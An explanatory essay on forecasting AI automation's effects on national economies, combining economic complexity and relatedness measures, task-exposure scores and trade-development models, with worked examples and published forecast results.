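# Forecasting where AI automation will hit national economies: economic complexity, relatedness and task exposure

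## The measures: comparative advantage, relatedness and task exposure

Economic complexity is a branch of economics that infers what a country can do from its exports or the jobs its people do. Researchers link products, industries or occupations in networks and use them to estimate which activities a country could take up next. Task exposure is a newer, separate measure of how much of each job artificial intelligence could do or greatly speed up, averaged over a country's workers. Policymakers draw on both. *Complexity* (Chacua and Hartog, 2026) lists Namibia, South Africa and Western Australia among the places where complexity methods have helped to identify promising industries. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of exposure ratings from 2023 as a central source of evidence in the debate about the future of work.

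Both methods are needed to predict which countries would lose the industries they would have entered next if AI took over call-centre work or routine coding. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) names India and the Philippines as countries that a large change in call-centre productivity would disrupt more than most. But for a poorer country, call centres may also be a stage on the way to bookkeeping, payroll or software support. If that stage disappears before the country reaches it, the country could lose that route into those industries without anyone being laid off.

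### Four things a forecast may be about

People who say that AI will "hit" a country may mean exposure, adoption, the displacement of workers or the loss of a diversification path. A country can experience one of these without the others, and a method that forecasts one well may be useless for forecasting the rest.

Task exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Many later studies rely on the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper does not predict when anyone will adopt the technology, and it does not separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one.

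Adoption is the actual use of AI by firms and workers. It depends on cost, internet access, regulation and habit as well as on what the software can do, so two countries with the same mix of jobs can adopt it at very different speeds.

Displacement means that people lose jobs, or never get hired, because of AI. Exposure doesn't necessarily lead to it. Murugan and colleagues cite a study of a large call centre where generative AI raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15%, with larger gains for less experienced staff. An employer could respond by cutting staff or by taking on more calls, so the productivity gain alone doesn't show whether jobs will be lost. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) labels each exposed task by whether automation would mainly substitute for the worker, mainly assist the worker, or could do both with neither clearly ahead. Roughly 45%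 to 55% of exposed tasks fall into the last group.

A diversification path is a sequence of new specialities that a country could plausibly enter from those it has. Losing one means failing to enter an industry that the country would otherwise have entered. Nobody can observe this loss directly, because it depends on what would have happened without automation. It can occur without displacing any workers. A country with no call centres has no call-centre workers to lay off, but it can still lose a path that would have run through that industry. A country may also lay off thousands of clerks and keep every path it had, if its other specialities lead to the same industries.

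### Comparative advantage, proximity and density

Estimates of a country's paths usually begin with trade data. Revealed comparative advantage (RCA) is a product's share of a country's exports divided by its share of world exports:

$$RCA_{cp} = \frac{X_{cp} \,/\, \sum_p X_{cp}}{\sum_c X_{cp} \,/\, \sum_{c,p} X_{cp}}$$

Here $X_{cp}$ is the value of product *p* that country *c* exports. If garments make up 6% of a country's exports and 2% of the world's, the country's RCA in garments is 3. An RCA of 1 or more counts as specialisation.

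Analysts then usually record only whether RCA is at least 1. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, explain that the ratio varies most for small economies and for products with small markets, and a cut at 1 removes the extremes. But a country whose RCA in a product slips from 1.05 to 0.95 loses a speciality though very little has changed in its factories. Because RCA compares shares, a country can also lose a speciality while exporting as much as before, if the rest of the world starts to export more of the same product. Setting the thresholds for "absent" and "present" far apart partly guards against this. Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009), in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, counted a product as a country's new export only if its RCA rose from below 0.1 in 1992 to 1 or more in 2000. This kind of entry from almost nothing is called an activation.

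The next step is to measure how alike two products are. One could compare their inputs, or the skills and machinery they need, but that requires deciding in advance which similarities matter. Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007), in *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, took a shortcut. Oil pipelines are of no use to a fruit exporter, whereas cold storage for one fruit will serve for another. So if two products need the same things, the same countries should tend to specialise in both, and an analyst can read the similarity off the trade records without ever listing the things. Proximity puts this into a formula:

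$$\varphi_{ij} = \min\{\,P(i \mid j),\; P(j \mid i)\,\}$$

$P(i \mid j)$ is the probability that a country specialises in product *i* given that it specialises in product *j*. Suppose 50 countries specialise in shirts, 10 in lace, and 8 in both. Then $P(\text{shirts} \mid \text{lace})$ is 0.8 and $P(\text{lace} \mid \text{shirts})$ is 0.16. The proximity of the two products is the smaller figure, 0.16. Taking the minimum makes the measure symmetric and keeps a rare product from looking close to every common one.

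Relatedness density turns these pairwise figures into a statement about one country and one product that it does not yet export in strength. It is the share of the product's total proximity that comes from products the country already specialises in:

$$\omega_{cj} = \frac{\sum_i x_{ci}\,\varphi_{ij}}{\sum_i \varphi_{ij}}$$

The term $x_{ci}$ is 1 if country *c* specialises in product *i* and 0 otherwise, so density always lies between 0 and 1.

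In a simplified world with four activities, accounting services have a proximity of 0.5 to call centres, 0.4 to garments and 0.1 to mining, which add up to 1.0. A country that specialises in call centres and garments has a density of (0.5 + 0.4) ÷ 1.0 = 0.9 around accounting, while a country that specialises only in mining has a density of 0.1. A country with only call centres has a density of 0.5, as does a country with garments and mining. If AI ended the first of these two countries' specialisation in call centres, its density would fall to 0, while the other's would stay at 0.5.

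A density of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of entry. Hidalgo (2023), in *The policy implications of economic complexity*, compares relatedness to a recommender system, which suggests films to people based on what similar people have watched. Relatedness likewise relies on patterns of co-occurrence without identifying their cause, which could be shared skills, climate, institutions or colonial history.

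### The product space

The product space is the network of products linked by proximity. Hidalgo, Klinger, Barabási and Hausmann built it from exports of 775 products in 1998–2000. Most pairs of products were only weakly related, with 65% of proximities below 0.2 and 5% equal to zero. To keep their map legible, they drew only the smallest set of strong links that connects all 775 products, plus every link with a proximity above 0.55.

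The map has a dense core of metal products, machinery and chemicals. Fishing, tropical and cereal agriculture, mining and forest products lie around it, and garments, textiles and electronics form separate clusters on its edge. Industrialised countries occupied the core, and East Asian countries were established in the garment, textile and electronics clusters. Latin America was further out, and sub-Saharan Africa exported very few product types, all at the far periphery. Countries entered nearby products more often than distant ones, so a country's position on the map might matter for its future.

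In a simulation in the same paper, a country enters every product whose proximity to one of its existing specialities meets a chosen threshold, then repeats the step from the enlarged set for up to 20 rounds. With the threshold at 0.55, Chile and South Korea both reached the core, South Korea much sooner. At 0.6, Chile spread very slowly, while South Korea filled the core after four rounds. At 0.65, Chile did not move at all. Small differences in how far a country can jump therefore decide whether it has a useful path. The simulation overstates every country's prospects because it treats entry as certain once a product is close enough. In the trade records, the chance of entering a product within five years was only about 15% even where the nearest existing speciality had a proximity of 0.8.

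The simulation also holds the network of proximities fixed. Hidalgo and colleagues justified this by arguing that the network changes much more slowly than countries' positions in it. The proximities of 1998–2000 had a correlation of 0.69 with those of 1990 and 0.66 with those of 1985. The network was fairly persistent, but links could still shift a good deal over fifteen years, and the period predates any technology that could write code or answer a customer's call.

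A more awkward gap is that the standard data cover goods, while call centres and accounting sell services. *Universal Database for Economic Complexity* (2021) notes that services are missing from Comtrade, the United Nations trade database behind most of this work, and from the usual complexity analyses. The International Monetary Fund publishes services data, but in much broader categories. *The Impact of Services on Economic Complexity* (Stojkoski, Utkovski and Kocarev, 2016) extended the complexity measures to services exports, so the mathematics is not the obstacle. The accounting example is hard to reproduce with real numbers because the available data are not detailed enough.

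### The Economic Complexity Index

Density describes one country and one product, while the Economic Complexity Index (ECI) gives a single number for a whole country. Hidalgo and Hausmann introduced the reasoning behind the index in 2009 by comparing a country to a child's bucket of Lego pieces and a product to a finished model. Someone who sees only the models can still infer something about the buckets. A child who builds many models, including some that hardly any other child can build, probably has many different pieces.

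The calculation starts with the number of products in which each country specialises (its diversity) and the number of countries that specialise in each product (its ubiquity). It then uses each count to correct the other. Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009) give the example of Malaysia and Pakistan, which tied on diversity because each specialised in 104 products. The corrections put Malaysia clearly ahead. On average, about 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's products, against 27.5 for Pakistan's. In the next round, the countries that shared Malaysia's products were also more diversified, with 163 specialities on average against 142 for those that shared Pakistan's.

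One can repeat this averaging, each time replacing each country's score with the average score of its products and each product's score with the average score of the countries that export it. Hidalgo and Hausmann called this procedure the method of reflections. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* (2015) explains that the scores become harder to interpret with each round and that, if the rounds continue forever, the averaging removes all differences and every country ends up with the same score.

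The modern definition avoids the endless rounds by asking which scores would be consistent with one another. A country's complexity should be the average complexity of its products, and a product's complexity (PCI, the Product Complexity Index) should be the average complexity of the countries that specialise in it:

$$ECI_c = \frac{1}{M_c}\sum_p M_{cp}\,PCI_p \qquad\quad PCI_p = \frac{1}{M_p}\sum_c M_{cp}\,ECI_c$$

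$M_{cp}$ is 1 if country *c* specialises in product *p* and 0 otherwise, $M_c$ is the country's diversity and $M_p$ is the product's ubiquity. Substituting one equation into the other gives a matrix of weights that links every country to every other, and each row sums to one. Giving every country the same score therefore solves the equations, but that solution doesn't distinguish between countries. The ECI is the next solution, the matrix's second eigenvector. It is the pattern of differences between countries that fades most slowly under repeated averaging.

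In an example from Hidalgo and Stojkoski, two of four countries specialise in three demanding products and the other two in three simple ones. On the economic complexity index (ECI), the first two countries score 1 and the other two −1. A fifth country that specialises in all six products would be the most diversified but would score 0, midway between the two groups. The common description of the ECI as a refined count of how many things a country makes is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete. Hidalgo and Stojkoski's model implies that the most capable economies should make somewhat fewer things than those just below them, which fits the high scores of small and rather specialised places such as Singapore and Switzerland. In the 2024 ranking that Chacua and Hartog reproduce, Japan comes first of 146 countries with 1.69 and Chad last with −3.52.

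The ECI gives each country a single score. Hidalgo and Hausmann found that countries whose complexity was high relative to their income tended to grow faster afterwards. But the score is only background for the question of lost industries, because two countries with the same score may be able to move into entirely different products.

### The same method applied to jobs

AI takes over tasks, which people perform as part of their occupations, so a network of occupations is more directly relevant to automation than a network of exports. Such a network links occupations by observed job moves, shared skills or co-location. *Urban Economies and Occupation Space* (Muneepeerakul, Lobo and colleagues, 2013) uses co-location to apply the product-space approach to 787 occupations in 364 US metropolitan areas. It replaces RCA with the location quotient, which is an occupation's share of local employment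 divided by its share of employment across all the areas. The location quotient has the same form as RCA, with workers in place of exports, and a value above 1 means the area specialises in that occupation.

They did not keep proximity, and their reason counts against the original product space as well. Imagine two very common occupations, each a speciality in 60% of cities, that have nothing to do with one another. Knowing that a city specialises in one leaves the chance of the other at 60%, so their proximity is 0.6, which looks like a strong tie. The team replaced it with a measure they called interdependency:

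$$\zeta_{ij} = \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} - 1$$

$P(i,j)$ is the probability that a city specialises in both occupations, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. The result is 0 for the pair of common occupations, as it should be. It is positive when two occupations occur together more often than chance would predict and negative when they do so less often, with a minimum of −1 for pairs that no city combines. In the 2010 data, 31.2% of pairs had negative values.

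Relatedness density counts every link as help, so adding a speciality can only raise a country's score. But if nearly a third of occupation pairs repel each other, some specialities may hinder others, and losing them could make those others easier to develop. This is less certain for countries than for cities. Muneepeerakul and colleagues chose American cities because workers and capital move freely among them under similar laws and in one language, which is not true between countries.

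### Task exposure, and what each measure leaves out

The definition of task exposure is simpler than anything above. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if access to a large language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that pass, sometimes with partial credit for tasks that need extra software. National exposure is the average over a country's workers:

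$$N_c = \frac{\sum_j L_{cj}\,e_j}{\sum_j L_{cj}}$$

National exposure is the average of the occupational exposure scores $e_j$, weighted by $L_{cj}$, the number of people in country *c* who work in occupation *j*. If 10% of workers are clerks with an exposure of 0.6, 40% are farmers with 0.1 and the remaining 50% have 0.2, national exposure is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.20. Murugan and colleagues calculate this average for 141 countries and state that it is not a forecast of adoption, wages or net job losses. They give each occupation the same score in every country, so a bookkeeper in Manila is rated the same as one in Munich, and national exposure differs only because countries have different mixes of occupations. Garg and colleagues instead rate each task separately for each country, arguing that the same task may be economic to automate where firms have digital records and connected systems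 but not where they lack them.

The product space does not account for AI. Its links show which products went together under earlier technology, but not why. If call centres and accounting are close because both need staff who write good English and keep orderly records, software that supplies those skills could break the link, or could make accounting easier to enter for countries that never had such staff. An analyst cannot distinguish these cases using the trade data. Removing call centres from the list of specialities by hand lowers the density around accounting in the earlier example from 0.9 to 0.4, but both the removal and the assumption that every other proximity stays the same are the analyst's judgements.

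Exposure scores cover the jobs people hold today, using a fixed list of tasks. Lund and colleagues object that such a list misses work that AI reorganises or creates. The scores are even less suited to measuring lost paths, because the formula has no term for industries a country has yet to enter. Two countries can both have a national exposure of 0.20 while one has a density of 0.9 around accounting and the other 0.1, even though only the first had much prospect of developing an accounting industry that AI could take away.

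## How AI could close or open a path to new industries

In the earlier example, a country that specialises in call centres and garments has a density of 0.9 around accounting services. AI could close the path from call centres to accounting in three ways. It could shrink the call centres. It could leave foreign clients with no reason to buy accounting from a low-wage country. Or it could change which capabilities the two industries share, so that running call centres no longer prepares a country for accounting.

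### What each loss does to density

If the call centres go, their term drops out of the sum. For a lost speciality *k* and a target industry *j*, the change in density is:

$$\Delta\omega_{cj} = -\frac{\varphi_{kj}}{\sum_i \varphi_{ij}}$$

In the example, the drop is 0.5 ÷ 1.0, so density falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Losing a mining speciality instead would lower density by only 0.1.

If accounting itself stops needing the country's workers, density does not change. Firms in London would use software for the bookkeeping they used to send abroad, but the country would still have its call centres and garment factories, and the proximities would still come from the old trade records. The country's measured prospects in accounting would therefore look as good as before.

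Weakening the link between two industries can raise a country's density even if nothing about the country has changed, because density is a share and the other links gain weight. Suppose AI takes over the routine writing and record-keeping that call centres and accounting both relied on, and their proximity drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Accounting's total proximity is then 0.6. Density around accounting falls from 0.5 to 0.17 in a country with only call centres, and from 0.9 to 0.83 in a country with call centres and garments. In a country with garments and mining, it rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

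The size of a loss also depends on how density is defined. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (Huang and Chen, 2025) divides by the number of the country's specialities instead of the target's total proximity. Under this formula, the country with call centres and garments starts at 0.45 and falls only to 0.40 if it loses the call centres. If it lost the garments instead, its density would rise to 0.5, because its remaining specialities would have a stronger average link to the target. This version is useful for ranking products within one country but a poor guide to what a country loses.

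### The shock has to come from somewhere else

The formula gives the fall in density from 0.9 to 0.4 if the call centres close, but not the chance that they will. Exposure scores are meant to fill that gap, but they are not probabilities of closure. An industry with an exposure of 0.6 might vanish, halve its staff, or cut its prices and grow, so there is no justification for treating the score as a 60% chance of losing the industry and calculating an expected density of 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. Estimating the probability would also require knowing how fast firms adopt the software, how much more clients buy when the price falls, and whether rival countries adopt it too.

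Another difficulty is that RCA barely changes when an industry shrinks at the same rate everywhere, as might happen with AI. A country where call centres earn 6% of exports, against 2% for the world, has an RCA of 3 in call centres. If AI halves call-centre exports everywhere, the shares become about 3.1% and 1.0%, and the RCA is still about 3. The country has lost half its call-centre exports but keeps its "speciality" and its density of 0.9. Its density drops to 0.4 only if it loses call centres much faster than the rest of the world does.

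The weight of 0.5 also does not measure how much call centres contribute to a later accounting industry. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026) applies the product-space method to goods used to build AI systems, and ranks the goods each country might move into next by relatedness multiplied by complexity. South Korea's top candidate in 2023 was optical instruments for inspecting semiconductors, with a relatedness of 0.257 and a complexity of 0.825. The paper uses these scores only to rank candidates, and cautions that the network statistics do not identify what any particular industry adds to later diversification.

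### Why cheap labour might stop helping

The argument that AI will do harm starts from how countries have moved into new industries so far. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a guest commentary, uses South Korea as its main example. Textiles in the 1960s paid for heavy industry in the 1970s, which led to electronics in the 1980s, and income per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020. Low wages let the country enter each market, and the work trained people who took their skills to other firms. Kenya is now trying something similar with services and hopes for a million outsourcing jobs in five years.

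How much a low wage helps depends on how much of the cost is wages. Baldwin and Forslid (2023), in *Globotics and Development*, write the cost advantage of a poor country *s* over a rich country *n* in industry *i* as:

$$\frac{c^n_i - c^s_i}{c^n_i} = \theta_L\left(1 - \frac{w^s a^s_i}{w^n a^n_i}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one unit, $w$ the wage, $a$ the labour needed per unit, and $\theta_L$ the share of labour in the rich country's costs. The formula assumes that machines and other inputs cost the same everywhere. Trade happens only if the advantage exceeds the cost of dealing across borders, which includes shipping, travel and misunderstandings.

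Baldwin and Forslid drew a hopeful conclusion about services from this. They assumed that robots would remove the labour from manufacturing, so factories would move close to their customers. They also assumed that digital technology would make services much cheaper to trade without making them much less labour-intensive. Poor countries could then sell their labour directly, following India's path instead of China's.

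By the same formula, poor countries can lose work if the assumption about services fails. Suppose labour makes up 60% of the cost of accounting in the rich country, and the poor country's labour cost per unit is 40% of the rich country's. The poor country's cost advantage is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If dealing across borders adds 45%, nobody offshores the work, but once video calls and shared files bring that down to 15%, offshoring saves money. If AI then cuts labour's share to 20%, the advantage shrinks to 12%, which is less than 15%, and the work moves back to the rich country even though the wage gap hasn't changed.

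The pair described their paper as a thought experiment, and in 2023 it was reasonable to suppose that automation still mostly affected factories. Newer evidence from firms' spending weakens that assumption. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI spending. At that rate, an equally productive worker paid a tenth of the original wage would still cost over three times as much as the software. The figure describes firms that chose to switch, presumably where switching was easiest, and total demand for labour could still rise, according to the paper. Even so, it shows that a large wage gap no longer guarantees an advantage in every service.

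### When a whole country gets poorer

Losing one export need not make a country poorer, since it can sell something else. Under certain conditions, though, labour-saving technology does. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, set up a model in which a poor country owns nothing but labour and exports labour-intensive parts. Rich economies combine these with capital, and world output is

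$$Y = K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. The price the poor country gets for its exports is what one more unit of labour adds to output, $(1-\alpha)Y/L$. Automation raises $\alpha$. Firms adopt it if capital per worker is above 1 in the model's units, and it pushes the price of labour down as long as capital per worker is below $e^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. Above that level, the gain in productivity outweighs the displacement.

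With 2 units of capital per worker, a rise in $\alpha$ from one third to one half increases world output per worker by 12% but cuts the price of labour by 16%, so the poor country loses in absolute terms. Countries that own capital earn more from it. A small rise in $\alpha$ from one third hurts countries with less than about 44% of the world's average capital per worker and helps the others. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may be among the winners, because its advantage no longer rests on cheap labour alone.

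These are short-run results. Over time, higher returns lead people to build up more capital, which raises wages again. If capital and labour are the only inputs and the long-run interest rate does not change, workers end up better off. If land or natural resources are scarce, workers can stay worse off permanently. Because the model has only one labour-intensive export, it can show a country's income falling but not a country failing to move from one industry to the next.

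### Premature de-professionalization

Economists already speak of premature de-industrialisation. Factory jobs peaked at around 30% of employment in today's rich countries but at only about 20% in upper-middle-income ones, and at lower incomes. In *Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper, Liu (2024) predicts the same pattern for high-skill services (finance, information technology and professional services), where employment would peak earlier and at a lower level of income. Liu coined the term "premature de-professionalization" for this.

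Two forces set the share of jobs in a sector in her model. As people get richer they spend more of their income on services, which pulls workers in. As workers become more productive, fewer of them can meet the demand, which pushes workers out. In growth rates:

$$\Delta \log L_i = (\varepsilon_i - \sigma)\,\Delta \log Y - (1-\sigma)\,\tau_i$$

$L_i$ is the sector's share of jobs, $\varepsilon_i$ measures how strongly demand for it rises with income, $\sigma$ is how easily consumers switch between sectors, $Y$ is real income and $\tau_i$ is the sector's productivity growth. Liu uses $\varepsilon = 1.6$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\tau = 2\%$ for high-skill services. Their share of jobs then grows only while real income grows by more than about 0.9% a year. If AI raises productivity growth to 3%, that threshold rises to about 1.4%. Income growth slows in the model as economies mature, so a higher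 threshold makes the share peak earlier. Without AI, the simulated share climbs from 1% to a peak of 8% after sixty years.

Small countries are hit harder because they take world prices as given. A small country keeps producing accounting services only if its productivity in accounting, relative to farming, is high enough at the world price. If AI cuts that price by a third, the ratio has to rise by half for the country to keep producing them. If it doesn't, and the same happens in manufacturing, the country ends up exporting commodities, with jobs only in farming and low-skill services. By the same condition, a country that adopts AI early can enter high-skill services without matching the leaders' productivity.

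The model falls short of a forecast. The 50% acceleration is Liu's assumption, and the effect on income is small, 2.4% after a hundred years if only high-skill services benefit. Labour is the only input, so AI can make workers more productive but can't replace them outright, and the model probably understates the harm as a result. It also leaves out what businesses buy from each other, so it probably understates the demand for high-skill services. The four sectors are too broad to show how a country moves from one industry to another. For example, Liu puts administrative support, which normally includes call centres, among the low-skill services that countries do not trade.

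In Liu's simulation, a commodity exporter caught in the "trap" loses skilled work but still grows richer as its farms become more productive, and cheaper imported services raise its income further. The loss may matter less for total employment than the word "trap" suggests, since high-skill services account for no more than 3% of jobs in India and the Philippines. It matters more for the country's later development. In one version of the model, the sector's productivity depends on how many people work in it, because Liu argues that a country needs a critical mass of workers to pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and can't easily write down.

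### AI as a supplier of missing know-how

The opposite argument is that AI could bring industries within reach. Ricardo Hausmann, who helped to create the product space, explains development by comparing it to Scrabble, a comparison that Yildirim and Moscatelli (2024) set out in *How Can Scrabble Guide Policymaking?* Letters are pieces of know-how and words are products. A place with the letters A, B, E and R can make BEAR, and with a Z it can also make ZEBRA. But know-how is hard to pass from one place to another.

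AI might change that last rule. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that AI performs cognitive tasks that usually need human expertise, which many poor countries lack. AI is also spreading fast. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, while middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The full volume, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), suggests that entry requirements may be falling in some occupations as generative AI takes on the more expert tasks.

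Schetter, Diodato and colleagues (2024), in *From Products to Capabilities*, give the formal version of the Scrabble rule. A country can make a product only if it lacks none of the capabilities that the product needs:

$$\sum_a (1 - C_{ca})\,P_{pa} = 0$$

$C_{ca}$ is 1 if country *c* has capability *a*, and $P_{pa}$ is 1 if product *p* requires it, so the sum counts the missing capabilities. Suppose accounting services need written English, orderly record-keeping, knowledge of foreign tax law and the trust of foreign clients. A call-centre country has the first two and lacks the others, while a mining country lacks all four. If AI supplies English and record-keeping to anyone who pays for it, both countries lack two. The mining country is then closer to accounting than before, while the call-centre country is no closer and has lost its advantage. If AI also supplies knowledge of the tax law,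 each country lacks one capability, and neither can enter until foreign clients trust it.

The automation that weakens the link between call centres and accounting may also make it easier for other countries to enter new industries. This need not make any of them rich, because a skill that every country can rent at the same price gives none of them an advantage. Schetter and colleagues count something as a capability only if it is not found everywhere and is hard to get from abroad. Competition would then depend on the capabilities that AI does not supply.

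The all-or-nothing rule is probably too strict. Huang and Chen assume that capabilities can substitute for one another, so lacking one reduces output but doesn't prevent it. Under this assumption, even a partial contribution from AI helps immediately, and a country with good software but little client trust could still win less demanding clients.

Some direct evidence comes from an experiment with 100 American and 100 South African online workers, described in RIETI's *The Unexpected Consequences of GenAI for Globalization* (2024), a Japanese research institute's summary of a talk by Baldwin. Half of each group used AI. Everyone wrote an email to a client, thought up an advertisement and analysed a table of sales. AI raised everyone's productivity and narrowed the gap between the two countries on every task. The Americans cost twice as much to hire. American professionals then tried to tell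 which country each answer came from. They were right 60% of the time when the workers had not used AI, and mostly could not tell when they had. Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade (2025) published the work in the *Harvard Business Review*.

Since guessing would be right about 50% of the time, the judges had little skill for AI to reduce. The narrower gap in quality is better evidence that AI makes foreign workers easier to hire. But every answer came from a person, so the study did not test AI working alone. Baldwin argued in the talk that generative AI assists workers and rarely replaces them. Kazuyuki Imazato, a Japanese official who commented, asked whether it might eventually automate whole service processes. The World Bank now describes AI as autonomously executing complex tasks, which makes it more pressing to compare people's answers with those of AI working alone.

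### Assistants, agents and the direction of trade

AI's autonomy affects who gains from it. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass hard problems up to more knowledgeable ones. In their model, AI that can only assist helps the least knowledgeable most, while AI that works by itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable and may replace the others.

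The two economists later extended the idea to trade, and IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* summarises the result. If AI agents have only basic knowledge, they take over routine work in emerging economies, and the best workers there move up into problem-solving, which the country might even begin to export. If the agents are as good as senior experts, rich countries become more dominant in problem-solving because they have the data centres, and they demand more routine work from abroad.

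An analyst who relied on density would misjudge both cases. With basic agents, the country's routine speciality shrinks and its density around more advanced services falls just as the country enters them. With expert agents, the speciality thrives and density holds up, but moving into problem-solving gets harder. The model leaves out the possibility that expert agents do the routine work too, in which case the country would also lose its stepping stone.

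### Know-how in teams and suppliers

A common objection to the hope that AI will open paths to new industries is that know-how can't be split into separate pieces. It is held by teams that have worked together, suppliers who know a firm's standards, and managers who have dealt with difficult clients. Baldwin and Forslid make a version of this point when they call people the "capital equipment" of modern services and stress the role of cities, where workers meet and learn from each other. If they are right, a country needs more than a chatbot that knows tax law to build an accounting industry.

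How far the objection holds depends on the kind of knowledge. Ide and Talamàs argue that AI, unlike earlier software, can acquire and apply tacit knowledge, so jobs are no longer safe just because they rely on knowledge people can't write down. A model can learn judgement from the work of thousands of bookkeepers, but it can't acquire a firm's record of delivering on time or a client's habit of calling one particular manager. The World Bank lists reliable infrastructure, good schools, strong institutions and data in local languages among the things AI depends on. Poor countries are short of these capabilities, and the Bank expects gains to come slowly where they are missing.

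The objection only partly weakens the case for stepping-stone industries. Software can replace much of what a call centre did for a country if its value lay in teaching English and record-keeping, but no currently available software can make up for its loss if its value lay in producing managers, foreign contacts and a reputation. Trade data cannot show which of these benefits matters more, and the answer may differ from one country to the next.

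AI also creates new work, some of which might serve as a first step into new industries. *What can poor countries sell in the AI age*, a blog post from Under Development, judges each candidate by whether it earns hard currency, employs many people and makes them more productive over time. Labelling data to train models fails the productivity test. On some projects in the Philippines, pay fell from $10 a task to less than a cent as the platform Remotasks moved work to cheaper countries, and in March 2024 Remotasks closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. In September 2025 the AI company xAI laid off about 500 general annotators to hire specialists. Data centres earn money, but a large one employs only 100 to 200 people. Farming employs millions but sheds workers as it becomes more productive. The post ends up favouring migration to rich countries for care work, which brings money home but does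 not build an industry in the workers' own countries.

### The assumption that the network stays put

Every relatedness forecast uses proximities from past trade to judge future entry, so it assumes that products exported by the same countries in the past will still be exported together. Hidalgo and colleagues could defend this assumption for the 1990s, when the network shifted slowly, but AI creates specific reasons to doubt it.

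The assumption fails when software supplies a capability that two industries used to share, as with English and record-keeping above. It also fails where low wages linked the industries. The same countries may specialise in garments and call centres only because both need many low-paid workers. If AI removes most of the labour from call centres and little from sewing, the same countries will no longer specialise in both, and those that follow a forecast based on the old link will pursue the wrong industries. The assumption also fails if AI agents move routine work and problem-solving between rich and poor countries, as Ide and Talamàs describe.

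Relatedness should predict new industries better where the links between industries depend on things software cannot deliver, such as ports or cold storage that can serve more than one fruit. Its predictions would also hold if AI raised productivity by similar proportions everywhere, since the pattern of specialities would then change little.

Re-estimating the network each year would show that a path had closed only after the fact, because proximities change only once countries have entered or left an industry. Schetter and colleagues instead measure what an industry requires by the occupations it employs, using American staffing data, and count two industries as distant if one needs many occupations that the other does not. An analyst could remove the occupations that AI seems likely to take over and recompute the distances before trade patterns change. Exposure scores are the obvious way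 to identify those occupations.

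## How well past exports predicted new ones

Anyone who claims that AI will close a country's path into accounting is assuming that the country would otherwise have taken it. Analysts base that assumption on relatedness, and they can check it against past exports. In an out-of-sample test, researchers build a forecast from the exports of some countries or years and compare it with what happened in others. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that a correct prediction supports a theory better than an explanation of past events does.

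Much of the early evidence for relatedness explained new specialities after the fact. In *Shooting High or Low*, Pinheiro, Alshamsi and colleagues (2018) studied the new specialities of 93 countries between 1965 and 2014. To exclude brief spikes, they counted a new speciality only if the country's RCA in that product stayed below 1 for the four years before entry and at 1 or more for the four years after. In 92.8% of cases, the new product was more related to the country's exports than the average product in which the country did not yet specialise.

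Suppose a country lacks 4,000 products and starts exporting 25 of them over the next five years, 23 of which come from the more related half. A forecast that it would enter all 2,000 products in that half would have been right about 1.2% of the time, far below 93%. Countries do favour related products, but they are still unlikely to enter any particular one.

### How much stays the same

*Product Progression* (Albora, Pietronero and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common test for forecasts of this kind, using the exports of 169 countries in 5,040 products from 1996 to 2018, from the United Nations' Comtrade database. Countries specialised in the product in about 10% of country–product pairs. A country that specialised in a product in 1996 had about a 64% chance of still doing so five years later. When a country did not specialise in a product, it did so five years later in about 4.7% of cases.

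At those rates, an average country has about 500 specialities, loses about 180 of them in five years and gains about 210 others. Few economies change that much. Albora and colleagues point out that many countries hover around an RCA of 1 in a product and cross that threshold back and forth.

The persistence baseline forecasts that each country will keep its current export pattern. On the same figures, it would be right for about 92% of all pairs. Almost any method looks impressive when the test includes every pair, because it can simply repeat what a country already exports. The team therefore set a second, harder task of forecasting activations. They kept only the pairs in which a country's RCA had stayed below 0.25 in every year up to 2013, and tested forecasts of which would reach 1 in 2018. Of these 411,991 pairs, 2,561 (0.6%) activated. The average country had about 2,400 candidates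 and activated 15.

Taken literally, the persistence baseline forecasts no activations, so it can't rank the candidates. Albora and colleagues therefore ranked them by their RCA in 2013. A product with an RCA of 0.2 comes ahead of one with 0.01, on the reasoning that the country has at least made a start. This RCA baseline uses no information about which products are related.

### Ten guesses for each country

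The team compared nine machine-learning algorithms with this baseline. The best ones combine many decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a country's exports to produce a forecast for one product. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a random part of the data, while XGBoost builds its trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. With trees, unlike with relatedness density, an existing speciality can lower the forecast for a new product.

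| Forecast of activations, 2013 to 2018 | Correct among top ten per country | Activations found, of 2,561 | False alarms | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 5.8% | 203 | 6,722 | 0.676 | 97.8% |
| Random forest | 5.3% | 213 | 8,079 | 0.697 | 97.5% |
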